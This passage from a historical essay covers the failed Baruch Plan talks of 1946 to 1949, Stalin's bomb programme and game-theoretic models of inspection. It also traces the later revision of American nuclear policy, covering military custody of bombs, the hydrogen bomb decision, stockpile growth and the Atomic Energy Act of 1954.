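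| When American bombs go | At some later stage; manufacture can continue until then | When the control system is working and penalties are in place | Within three months of the convention's entry into force |

### What each side would risk at each stage

If the Soviet Union and the United States both accepted an Authority and one of them then walked out, the other's losses would depend on how far the handover had gone. Neither the consultants nor Baruch set a timetable, but Acheson's committee outlined an order for handing over information and plants. The table follows that order and assumes that the United States would give up its bombs last.

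| Stage just completed | What the United States has lost if the Soviet Union quits | What the Soviet Union has lost if the United States quits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Talks in the UNAEC | Some secret theory | Nothing that it has to reveal |
| 2. Treaty ratified, Authority created | Most of its other scientific secrets, but not its industrial methods or bomb designs | Little beyond its formal promise |
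| 3. Authority controls raw materials | Its own ore and its knowledge of ores and refining | The location and size of its uranium deposits, and the ore for a bomb programme of its own |
| 4. Authority runs production plants | Its industrial methods and its legal title to Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any plants that it has started to build |
| 5. Authority takes over explosives | Its bombs and their designs | Any progress towards a bomb, and the time it could have spent on one |

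The United States would risk very little at the first stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures might save as much as a year for an industrial country that could otherwise have built a bomb in five, and seriously doubted whether any country except Britain or Canada could build one that quickly. A committee of seven leading project scientists had already sorted American secrets by how safely the government could release them. The consultants found that the information the UNAEC needed was already public, ready for immediate release, or in the group the scientists wanted to release eventually even without international control.

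The third stage would be the worst for the Soviet Union. By then, foreign geologists would have surveyed its territory, and it would have given up its independent supply of uranium. The Americans would have put their ore under the Authority too, but they would still have their bombs and the plants to make more. If they withdrew, the Soviet Union would have to restart its programme against a country that was still armed and knew where the Soviet mines were.

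By the fourth stage the Americans have much more to lose. They have revealed how the plants work, and the Authority may have built one in the Soviet Union. If the Soviet government seizes that plant, it could have a bomb in about a year. But the United States can take back Oak Ridge and Hanford just as easily, and it still has finished bombs.

The two sides would be closest to equal after the fifth stage. Neither would legally own a bomb, both would have plants within reach, and each would need roughly a year to build an arsenal. The Americans would have the advantage of experience. The Soviet Union would have to trust that the United States had not hidden any bombs, although an article published by the IAEA argues that the American stock was still too small to conceal a significant number.

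The consultants intended the United States to be relatively safe throughout, and required that if any plan collapsed, a nation "such as the United States" would still be fairly secure compared with others. They thought the timetable would decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it could work. This distinction is less convincing for a plan that needed Soviet consent, since its timetable made the Soviet Union wait longest for any benefit.

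Gromyko's sequence shifts the risk to the United States. Three months after his convention took effect, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have given up only the right to make them. No inspectors would be in place to discover whether the Soviet government was secretly building one. The United States would still have its plants, trained people and designs, so it could build new bombs much faster than the Soviet Union could build its first. The greater danger for the Americans is that they might not know when they needed to start rebuilding.

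One possible compromise between these two orders was for the United States to stop assembling bombs while the Authority surveyed for uranium, which is close to what Bush had suggested in November 1945. Acheson's committee deliberately left open when bomb production should end, and Baruch made its end conditional on a working control system. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes the UNAEC's treatment of the transition as "inconclusive".

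### The vote of 30 December 1946

The UNAEC worked in committees through the summer and autumn. Its scientific and technical committee found no technical reason to think control was infeasible, but the political disagreement remained. On 13 November the commission decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on 5 December for the commission to adopt, in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. It contained the main points of the American plan, including the end of the veto for violators.

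The commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none. The United States, Britain, France, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were due to leave the Security Council two days later and so lose their seats on the commission.

No country had a veto in the UNAEC, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked the report there by voting against it. On 31 December the commission's chairman sent the report to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

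## Why international control failed, 1946 to 1949

Baruch's appointment ended on 4 January 1947, five days after the UNAEC voted for his plan. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman (1947) called the ten-to-nothing vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The plan still needed Soviet consent, and the UNAEC spent almost three more years trying to get it.

### The last years of the UNAEC

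In March 1947 the Security Council sent the question back to the commission. Gromyko told the council that month that an international owner of atomic plants would interfere in Soviet economic life. In June he offered a fuller scheme, under which governments would keep their plants and an international commission would inspect the declared ones periodically and could investigate others on suspicion. The majority thought the scheme far too weak.

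*The Baruch Plan*, Wu's study for Congress, recounts that the UNAEC issued a second report that September and a third in May 1948. In the third, its members admitted they had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union then vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work. In the autumn the General Assembly backed the majority's plan and asked for more talks. Soviet delegates, who had previously wanted the ban on weapons to come first, now offered to let the ban and the control agreement take effect at the same time.

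The talks stopped in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet test. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional forces. The Soviet Union had changed its position on inspection and on the order of steps, but neither side had given way on who would own the plants.

### Stalin's bomb programme

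The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Beria and Kurchatov copied the Nagasaki design that Fuchs had described for their first bomb, because they knew it worked. They still had to make the plutonium themselves. Kurchatov's group started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC vote, and a large production reactor in the Urals followed in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its copy in Kazakhstan, with a force equal to about 20,000 tons of ordinary explosive.

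The Soviet project took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first test, compared with 31 for the Americans. Information from spies spared it some design mistakes, but it still had to build the same heavy industry in a country that the war had wrecked. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet project cost more than the Manhattan Project.

For a long time, historians had little evidence of what Stalin wanted from the talks. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, told the Nuclear Museum in an interview that he had relied on official statements, opaque military writing and whatever the American government released, until "things opened up" in the late 1980s. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives his reading of the cables Stalin and Molotov exchanged in late 1946, when Molotov was at the United Nations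 in New York.

In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in a speech as a way to keep the American monopoly. The Americans replied that his proposals left out international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him add permanent control through "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later.

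Holloway doubts that this made an agreement likely. He thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and needed a reasonable-looking alternative to the Baruch Plan to do so. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

In December 1946 Stalin had one experimental reactor and was 32 months from a test, so the Carnegie Endowment (2005) exaggerates when it explains the Soviet refusal partly by how close he was to having a bomb. His crash programme does not prove that he would have refused every deal, since the United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated. His other views are better evidence: according to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians find that he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, was not much afraid of an arms race and expected to catch up. The cables show that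 he would accept inspection on paper, under a council where he had a veto, but not what he would have accepted from inspectors who could override him.

### Whether Baruch spoiled an acceptable offer

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, blamed the American terms while the talks were still going on. On 23 July 1946 he wrote Truman a long letter arguing that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" in the negotiations, American ignorance of its atomic research and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, factories to make more, long-range bombers and bases around the world. He argued that it was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both kinds of information at once, before the Americans decided whether to continue.

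Truman had asked for the letter, but in a private note of 17 September (Truman Library, 1946) he recalled telling his staff it was "a great political document". The Commerce Department published the letter the next day because it was about to leak, according to the press report *Wallace Again*. Two days later, after a wider row over Wallace's foreign policy views, Truman demanded his resignation.

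Baruch met Wallace on 27 September and then went to the newspapers. In The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* (1946), he claimed that Wallace had admitted his errors in private but would not sign a correction their staffs had drafted. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace denied misreading the plan and replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position had "created the impasse".

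Wallace was unfair to Baruch in suggesting that the United States would be free to decide after each stage whether to continue. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the stages in advance, so the United States would not legally have had that choice. But it could still have walked out after the survey of Soviet ore, so Wallace was right to complain that the Soviet Union would have to give up its bargaining advantages first. That complaint applied equally to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

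The veto was in dispute because Baruch had added a demand to abolish it. At the end of October 1946, the Ashburton Guardian's *United States' Stand* (1946) reported him as saying that the United States would refuse any agreement that included a veto. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this demand pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they liked, including war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. Nor would abolishing the veto persuade them to fight if they were unwilling.

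This is a strong argument about punishment, but the veto also had political uses. The United States and its allies had a majority in most UN bodies, and Skobeltsyn expected any controlling authority to be "in reality, probably… American". Without the veto, that majority could have declared the Soviet Union in violation and claimed legal authority to attack it. Baruch was demanding that the Soviet Union give up a real political protection, though this would have brought the United States little military benefit.

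If a more flexible negotiator had dropped the demand, the talks would probably have gone better for a while. But the Soviet Union would still have objected to international ownership and to the United States giving up its bombs last, two terms Baruch had inherited from the consultants.

### What inspectors would have learned

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more general explanation for failures like this one. Its starting point is that an arms race wastes resources the two rivals could have shared, so some agreement should leave both better off. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why rivals fail to agree, because a government can always open its territory enough to make any cheating obvious.

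One explanation is that inspectors checking whether a state is cheating also learn where its factories are and how well it can defend them. An agreement has to allow enough access to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the other side is tempted to exploit what it learns (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

In the model, one state may arm and another watches it. Suppose the Soviet Union may build a bomb and the United States watches. The numbers below are invented, but the conditions come from the model.

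- What they are bargaining over is worth 1 a year. Each later year counts for 0.9 of the one before, which makes 10 in total.
- Without a deal they end up in a war or an arms race. This destroys 2, leaving the United States with 5 and the Soviet Union with 3.
- A secret bomb programme costs the Soviet Union 0.1 a year and has one chance in four of succeeding. With a bomb, it could bargain for 8.
- Inspectors catch a secret programme with probability *p* each year. What they learn also raises the American share after a conflict from 5 to *W*, leaving the Soviet Union with 8 − *W*.

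The transparency requirement is then

$$0.9\,(0.25 + 0.75p) \times 2 \;\geq\; 0.9 \times 0.25 \times W - 0.1$$

The left side is the most that the Soviet Union can lose by cheating. It equals the 2 that the agreement saves, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either by the inspectors or because the bomb works. The right side is the expected gain from a bomb, minus the cost of the programme.

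For the security requirement, add up what each side could get by breaking the agreement openly. The United States could keep everything for a year and then use what the inspectors had found. The Soviet Union could expel them and race for a bomb. Together these must not exceed the 10 that the agreement preserves:

$$1 + 0.9W - 0.1 + 0.9\,(0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times 3) \leq 10$$

This holds if *W* is at most about 5.86. The table compares a country where inspectors learn few other secrets with one where they learn many.

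| Access for inspectors | *p* | *W*, open country | Result | *W*, secretive country | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared plants | 0.3 | 5.1 | Cheating pays | 5.3 | Cheating pays |
| Suspected sites too | 0.7 | 5.3 | Deal holds | 6.6 | Too exposed |
| Anywhere at any time | 0.9 | 5.4 | Deal holds | 7.25 | Too exposed |

A compromise does not help the secretive country. If *W* rises linearly with *p*, deterring a secret programme requires about a 68 per cent chance of catching it, but the country becomes too exposed at about 47 per cent. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

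The Soviet Union of 1946 was secretive. The state owned the factories and censored the press, and it had good reason to hide how weak the war had left it. Inspectors could have exposed that weakness and identified targets for American bombers. Fear of an attack was reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, who favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

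Inspection worried American officials too. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, concluded that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but reveal more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, although nothing else could confirm Soviet compliance.

Nuclear technology may not be the hardest technology to control through inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Military and civilian nuclear programs are hard to tell apart, because a power reactor also makes plutonium. But nuclear technology has few uses and sits in a small number of places, so inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets than they would with a more widespread technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is why states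 have been able to accept intensive nuclear inspections in later agreements.

The American plan of 1946 began with control of uranium ore, which would have sent foreign geologists across the whole Soviet Union. Inspecting only reactors and enrichment plants would have required visits to far fewer places. That narrower plan might have exposed less of the country, but it would have made a secret plant supplied by a secret mine easier to run.

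This explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure *W* for 1946, and it is easy to call the trade-off severe after talks have failed. Coe and Vaynman partly address this problem with evidence from the 1980s. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a ban on intermediate-range missiles while the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. They reached agreement in 1987 after redesigning the inspections to reveal less, although a change of Soviet leader also helped.

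### How long Americans expected to be alone

Many American officials saw little need to hurry, because they expected to have the only bombs for a long time. The main forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb compare with its first test, in August 1949, as follows.

| Forecaster | Date | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | In three or four years | One to two years early |
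| Groves | Spring 1945 | In twenty years | About sixteen years late |
| The Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first use of an American bomb | A year early at most |
| Central Intelligence Group, forerunner of the CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Up to four years late |
| CIA | July 1948 and July 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly four years late |

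On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts circulated an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The scientists' estimates were better largely because they reasoned from what the work required, which they knew from having done it. Groves had run the same project but thought little of Soviet industry. In 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that comparing it with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

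Groves had another reason for confidence. In June 1944 the American and British governments had set up a secret body, the Combined Development Trust, to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. Its most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had by far the richest ore then known. By the end of 1945 Groves estimated that the trust controlled about 97 per cent of the world's uranium production. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore, and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques".

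Bush and Conant warned in 1944 that the United States could not monopolise raw materials. Extracting uranium from low-grade ore mostly took labour. Miners had to dig a thousand tons of ore containing 0.1 per cent uranium to yield a ton of metal, which would ruin a company but was possible for a government that could order people into mines. The Soviet Union dug uranium in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. In 1945 its scientists also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought had saved about a year.

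The attempt also complicated the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe note that negotiations risked exposing it, and it would have looked bad because the American plan's first step was to survey other countries' ore.

People's support for international control matched how long they expected the American monopoly to last fairly well. Bush, Conant and the Franck committee expected a short monopoly and wanted an agreement, while Groves expected a long one and did not. But people who wanted an agreement also had a reason to stress how soon the monopoly would end. When it did end, the American government did not make a better offer, and within five months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. An accurate forecast in 1946 might therefore have led to a larger American arsenal rather than a compromise.

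### The case for calling failure overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that there were more causes than it needed. Even if Truman's government had been better organised and better informed, they think, the talks would probably have failed. They name several circumstances that might have changed the outcome:

- a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power
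- less conflict between the two countries over Europe and Asia
- rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find
- leaders who looked much further ahead or feared an arms race much more
- a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, or threats that stopped it

The last would have been a way of imposing control rather than agreeing on it. They also mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives this some general support. According to the New Books Network's summary, she argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader can make arms control possible between enemies.

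A long list of obstacles doesn't show that failure was overdetermined, because the obstacles may share a cause. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the ones they list were interrelated. Distrust made inspection look like spying, increased the importance of the order of the stages, and made the bomb more attractive to both governments. Reducing that distrust early enough might have weakened several of the obstacles at once.

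Historians who see a missed chance usually place it during the war. Martin Sherwin, who wrote about Bohr's campaign of 1944, thought Roosevelt wasted an opportunity by refusing to approach Stalin. The United States could have told Stalin about the project with little risk, since he already knew of it from his spies, and his suspicion grew partly from seeing his allies hide it from him. A related argument about 1946 is that the American government never offered to give up anything important early, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered such an offer.

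Both arguments show that American policy was worse than it had to be, but neither gives much reason to think that Stalin would have accepted international control. His project began before Hiroshima, and a wartime message from Roosevelt would not have made him more willing to admit foreign inspectors. An early approach could probably have achieved, at best, a slower and less hostile arms race, though that would still have been worthwhile.

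### Whether more time would have helped

The UNAEC chose its own deadline of December 1946, which came just as the Soviet position was starting to change. Stalin had approved inspection bodies only seven weeks before the vote. With a few more months, the delegates might have found out what he meant by them. But the talks continued for nearly three years after the vote, and two significant Soviet concessions did not bring an agreement close. The American government had time to improve its offer during those years but did not want to.

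Delay also gave the Soviet Union less reason to stop work on a bomb, since every month brought it closer to having one. Wallace acknowledged in his letter that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had matched the United States. Equality would have removed the problem of one side having to disarm first, but by the time the two countries approached it, they had thousands of weapons to give up.

More time to negotiate before August 1945 would have helped more than extra years in the UNAEC. Until then, the Soviet Union had no crash programme to stop, the United States had no arsenal to surrender, and the two countries were still allies. Roosevelt had time to approach the Soviet Union between Bohr's visit in August 1944 and his own death the following April, but he chose to keep the project secret.

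## How the American settlement was revised, 1947 to 1957

When Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it expected to revise the law later and left room for a treaty, which was never concluded. By 1957, the armed forces held thousands of nuclear weapons, private companies could run reactors, and allies had regained some access to American nuclear information. Government ownership of fissile material and the category of Restricted Data remained in force.

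### The custody dispute of 1948

When the AEC took over the Manhattan Project's property at the end of 1946, the army asked to keep some of the bombs, but the AEC kept them all. Two histories written inside the government describe what followed: *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Pentagon's atomic energy office, and Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*.

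In November 1947 the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the armed forces to the AEC, asked for custody of all finished bombs. Its officers argued that the forces needed custody to reach the weapons quickly and to gain enough experience handling them to rely on them. David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants on international control and now chaired the AEC, refused. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also wanted his own people to inspect them, because the laboratory used the inspections to learn how to improve them.

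On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, raised with the president the question of who should hold the bombs. He argued that splitting responsibility between an agency that stored them and a force that assembled and dropped them risked confusion in an attack. Lilienthal replied that the bomb's political consequences were too wide to treat it as just another weapon.

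Truman refused the transfer two days later. He had already told Forrestal he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. His formal letter cited public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. According to Forrestal's diary, he privately mentioned the coming election and suggested reconsidering afterwards. The election can't have been the main reason, since he gave the same answer in April 1949, five months after winning it. CrimeReads describes an earlier meeting at which Lilienthal assured Truman that the AEC did not want to use the weapons, and Truman answered that this was why he believed in a civilian commission.

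Military custody would not have ended civilian control altogether, because a 1947 law had put the armed forces under a civilian secretary of defense, a post Forrestal held. But his authority over the services was weak. James Webb, Truman's budget director, had watched the president reprimand the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1948 for ignoring instructions, and told Lilienthal it was a terrible idea to give bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services."

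### NSC-30 and the authority to use the bomb

The officers also wanted to know whether they would ever be allowed to use the bomb. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the army's bill in 1945 and was now secretary of the army, asked the National Security Council to decide this and say who could give the order. He listed the Joint Chiefs acting on their own initiative as one possibility. "The President and the Bomb" takes his request and the State Department's uncertain reply as evidence that the president's sole authority was not yet obvious to officials.

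The council's staff answered on 10 September in a paper known as NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. They recommended that the forces plan to use atomic weapons, that the president decide on their use when war came, and that nobody decide anything in advance. They gave several reasons for waiting:

- Nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war.
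- A public debate might make Soviet leaders doubt that the United States would use the bomb, and so encourage an attack.
- Western Europeans, who relied on the bomb for protection, would be alarmed.
- Americans should face the moral question, if at all, in a real emergency.

The Joint Chiefs agreed, though under the paper they were still basing their strategy on a weapon they did not possess and might not be allowed to use.

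NSC-30 did more to establish the president's authority than any statute. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, the White House stated that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". (Wainstein reproduces the statement but misprints the year as 1946.) The 1946 Act contains no such rule, but while the AEC held every bomb, the president's power to order deliveries had much the same effect. Once the forces had their own bombs, the president's control over their use depended on his position as commander in chief and on the orders he gave.

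### How the armed forces got the bombs

The design of the bombs made a compromise possible. In the weapons of the 1940s, the fissile core was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use. The president could let the armed forces hold the rest of the bomb while the AEC kept the capsules.

By 1950 the armed forces were already doing most of the work of looking after stored weapons. One storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. That March the AEC itself proposed handing over the weapons' non-nuclear parts to the forces, and on 14 June Truman approved the transfer of 90 sets of these parts for training. The Korean War, which began eleven days later, sped up the move overseas, and by the end of July another 89 sets were in Britain with American bombers.

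Truman released the first complete bombs on 6 April 1951, while Chinese armies were fighting the Americans in Korea. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, received nine as Truman's personal representative, and the air force moved them to Guam that June. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, had learned of the Joint Chiefs' request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met.

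The later steps all came by presidential decision too:

| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 10 September 1952 | Truman agrees that the forces should hold all weapons kept abroad, and as many at home as readiness requires |
| 20 June 1953 | Eisenhower releases capsules to match the non-nuclear sets at overseas sites where the United States needs nobody's permission, in practice Guam and aircraft carriers |
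| 1 December 1954 | Eisenhower approves large-scale dispersal to bases at home and abroad |
| 29 August 1955 | He includes hydrogen bombs, but keeps weapons above 600 kilotons in AEC custody |
| 4 April 1956 | He approves the automatic transfer of all remaining finished weapons if a senior commander declares a defense emergency |
| 2 February 1957 | Military officers become the AEC's custodians for the large weapons at every dispersed site |

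In *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, Lay (1952) circulated the first of these decisions to the three agencies concerned. The decision set a principle that left the AEC little say, since the armed forces would always argue that readiness required more.

The 1955 rule was hard to apply. At bases that stored the largest weapons, an AEC employee had to approve the insertion of any capsule and be present for it. He depended on the military's communications to hear from his own agency. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained that a civilian on an ammunition ship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. By 1957 an officer could hold the weapons on the AEC's behalf, so civilian custody was mainly a formality. Eisenhower ended it for all dispersed weapons in 1959.

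Speed was the armed forces' best argument. In March 1953 the AEC estimated that an order to transfer the stockpile would take twelve minutes to get from the president to the storage sites. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the estimate assumed ideal conditions. An exercise in June 1955 supported his objection, revealing serious delays in authorising the transfer and notifying the sites.

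The president kept the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons but delegated some of it in advance. In April 1956 Eisenhower authorized commanders to use them in the air defense of the United States. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. According to the National Security Archive, which obtained the guidelines, commanders could, for example, attack incoming bombers without asking. If Soviet forces attacked the United States itself, a senior commander had to make every effort to reach the president before retaliating. Commanders who acted under these instructions would still be carrying out a president's order, though he would have given it without knowing the circumstances.

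Congress did not need to amend the law for any of these changes. The delivery clause of the 1946 Act already covered the transfers of bombs to the armed forces, and the 1954 Act repeated it almost word for word. Presidential practice determined how many bombs the forces held, where they kept them and who could order their use, and Truman and Eisenhower changed it by letter, usually in secret.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

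A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and its power has no obvious upper limit. Edward Teller and others had studied the idea since 1942, but it had never been a priority. On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, urged his colleagues to make an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, and the AEC asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

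The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and eight of the nine members attended. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of an effort to build the hydrogen bomb but could not conclude that the country should avoid it. The committee also heard from the State Department's counsellor, the commission's head of intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

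All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the bomb, although they thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. They recommended making more fissile material and a wider range of fission weapons instead. They disagreed about how absolute the refusal should be, and explained their reasons in two annexes.

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They thought the United States should never make the weapon. It would be too powerful for almost any military target, so its use would mean killing civilians on a vast scale, and it might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

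Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They condemned the hydrogen bomb in even stronger terms, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the president invite other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop it. Fermi and Rabi argued that the pledge needed no inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could probably detect the test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

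This proposal avoided the difficulty that had done so much damage to the Baruch Plan, because a state could watch for distant explosions without seeing inside anyone's factories. But it would not have stopped secret research, so a government could have prepared in advance and broken the pledge with a head start.

Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and McMahon argued for the hydrogen bomb from the premise that the Soviet Union would probably pursue one whatever the Americans chose. The Joint Chiefs called sole Soviet possession of the weapon intolerable, but they asked only for work to find out whether it was feasible, not for a crash programme. They also rejected the moral distinction between it and other weapons, since they considered war itself immoral. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of strategy finished in April 1950, after the decision, makes the political case that the Soviet Union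 could put much greater pressure on the rest of the world if it had the weapon first.

The AEC's commissioners split three to two against an immediate effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and reported to Truman on 9 November 1949. Ten days later he referred the question to Lilienthal; Acheson, now secretary of state; and Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal at Defense. The three met only twice. After the second meeting, on 31 January 1950, they went to the White House with a recommendation to proceed. Lilienthal started to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short by asking whether the Russians could do it. The meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. That day he announced that he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

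The decision on the hydrogen bomb came 130 days after Truman announced the Soviet test and 93 days after the advisers' report. Twenty-one people had a formal part in it: the nine advisers, the five commissioners, Secretaries Acheson and Johnson, four members of the Joint Chiefs and the president. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had eighteen members, pressed for the bomb, and scientists and staff took part without a formal role. The 1946 Act had taken 360 days, with open hearings and votes in both houses. The public heard of the hydrogen bomb during the debate only because Senator Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the army's old bill, mentioned it on television on 1 November.

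Truman had less reason to hurry than it seemed, since nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. The design that Teller had been promoting did not work. Early in 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam found a different one, which the United States tested on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as about 10 million tons of ordinary explosive, some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. A panel led by Oppenheimer had suggested postponing the test while the government sought a ban on such tests, but the government went ahead. American restraint alone probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, later wrote that Stalin would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The Fermi-Rabi pledge differed from unilateral restraint, but nobody proposed it to Moscow.

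By Capoccia and Kelemen's standard for critical junctures, Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb may matter less than its speed suggests. If he had refused, the bomb's lasting supporters in Congress, the air force and the AEC would have tried again. The Korean War broke out less than five months later, and he would then have had great difficulty holding to his refusal.

### The growth of the stockpile

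The stockpile of April 1947 shocked Truman when Lilienthal described it. The Pentagon history puts it at about 13 bombs, while other accounts report seven. The table gives Wainstein's figures for the nuclear weapons that the AEC and the armed forces each held at the end of the fiscal year.

| 30 June | AEC | Armed forces | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
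| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 169 |
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 298 |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 2,280 |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 5,828 |

On average the stockpile doubled about every fourteen months over these ten years. A year later the forces held more than half of it.

The stockpile grew fastest, in proportion, before the Soviet test. Trials in the spring of 1948 had proved designs that needed less fissile material for each bomb, so the AEC could make more bombs from the material it had. Officials were also moving towards a decision to expand production before the test. Forrestal had decided after the Berlin crisis that nuclear weapons were the cheapest way to provide security. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent the AEC a much larger statement of requirements, and officials had already drafted a report supporting the increase when Truman announced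 the Soviet explosion. The test and the Korean War then removed the resistance to expanding production.

Until about 1949, the planned size of the stockpile depended on how much the AEC could produce. After that, the armed forces stated what they needed and the government built plants to supply it. Lilienthal thought the military's figures were arbitrary. In hearings before the Joint Committee in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the army's total requirement at 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. He estimated that one field army might fire 423 in a day of intense fighting. An air force general testified that he would like a fantastic number, but he and the admiral who testified were satisfied with the planned figures.

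### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Congress had assumed an American monopoly, scarce uranium and no civilian industry when it wrote the 1946 Act. By 1954 the monopoly was gone and uranium was plentiful. Several groups of power companies and manufacturers had asked to study reactors, and Britain was building a nuclear power station. In December 1953 Eisenhower had promised the United Nations that the United States would share peaceful technology, but the 1946 Act forbade most such sharing. Congress passed a new law after a long Senate fight over patents and public power, and Eisenhower signed it on 30 August 1954.

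The most important change was that private companies could now own and operate reactors, though they could not own the fuel, because Section 52 kept all "special nuclear material", the Act's new name for fissile material, as government property. A company leased its enriched uranium from the AEC and had to hand over any plutonium its reactor made, for which the AEC paid a fair price. The arrangement resembles the licensed power stations of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, with the AEC in place of the international Authority.

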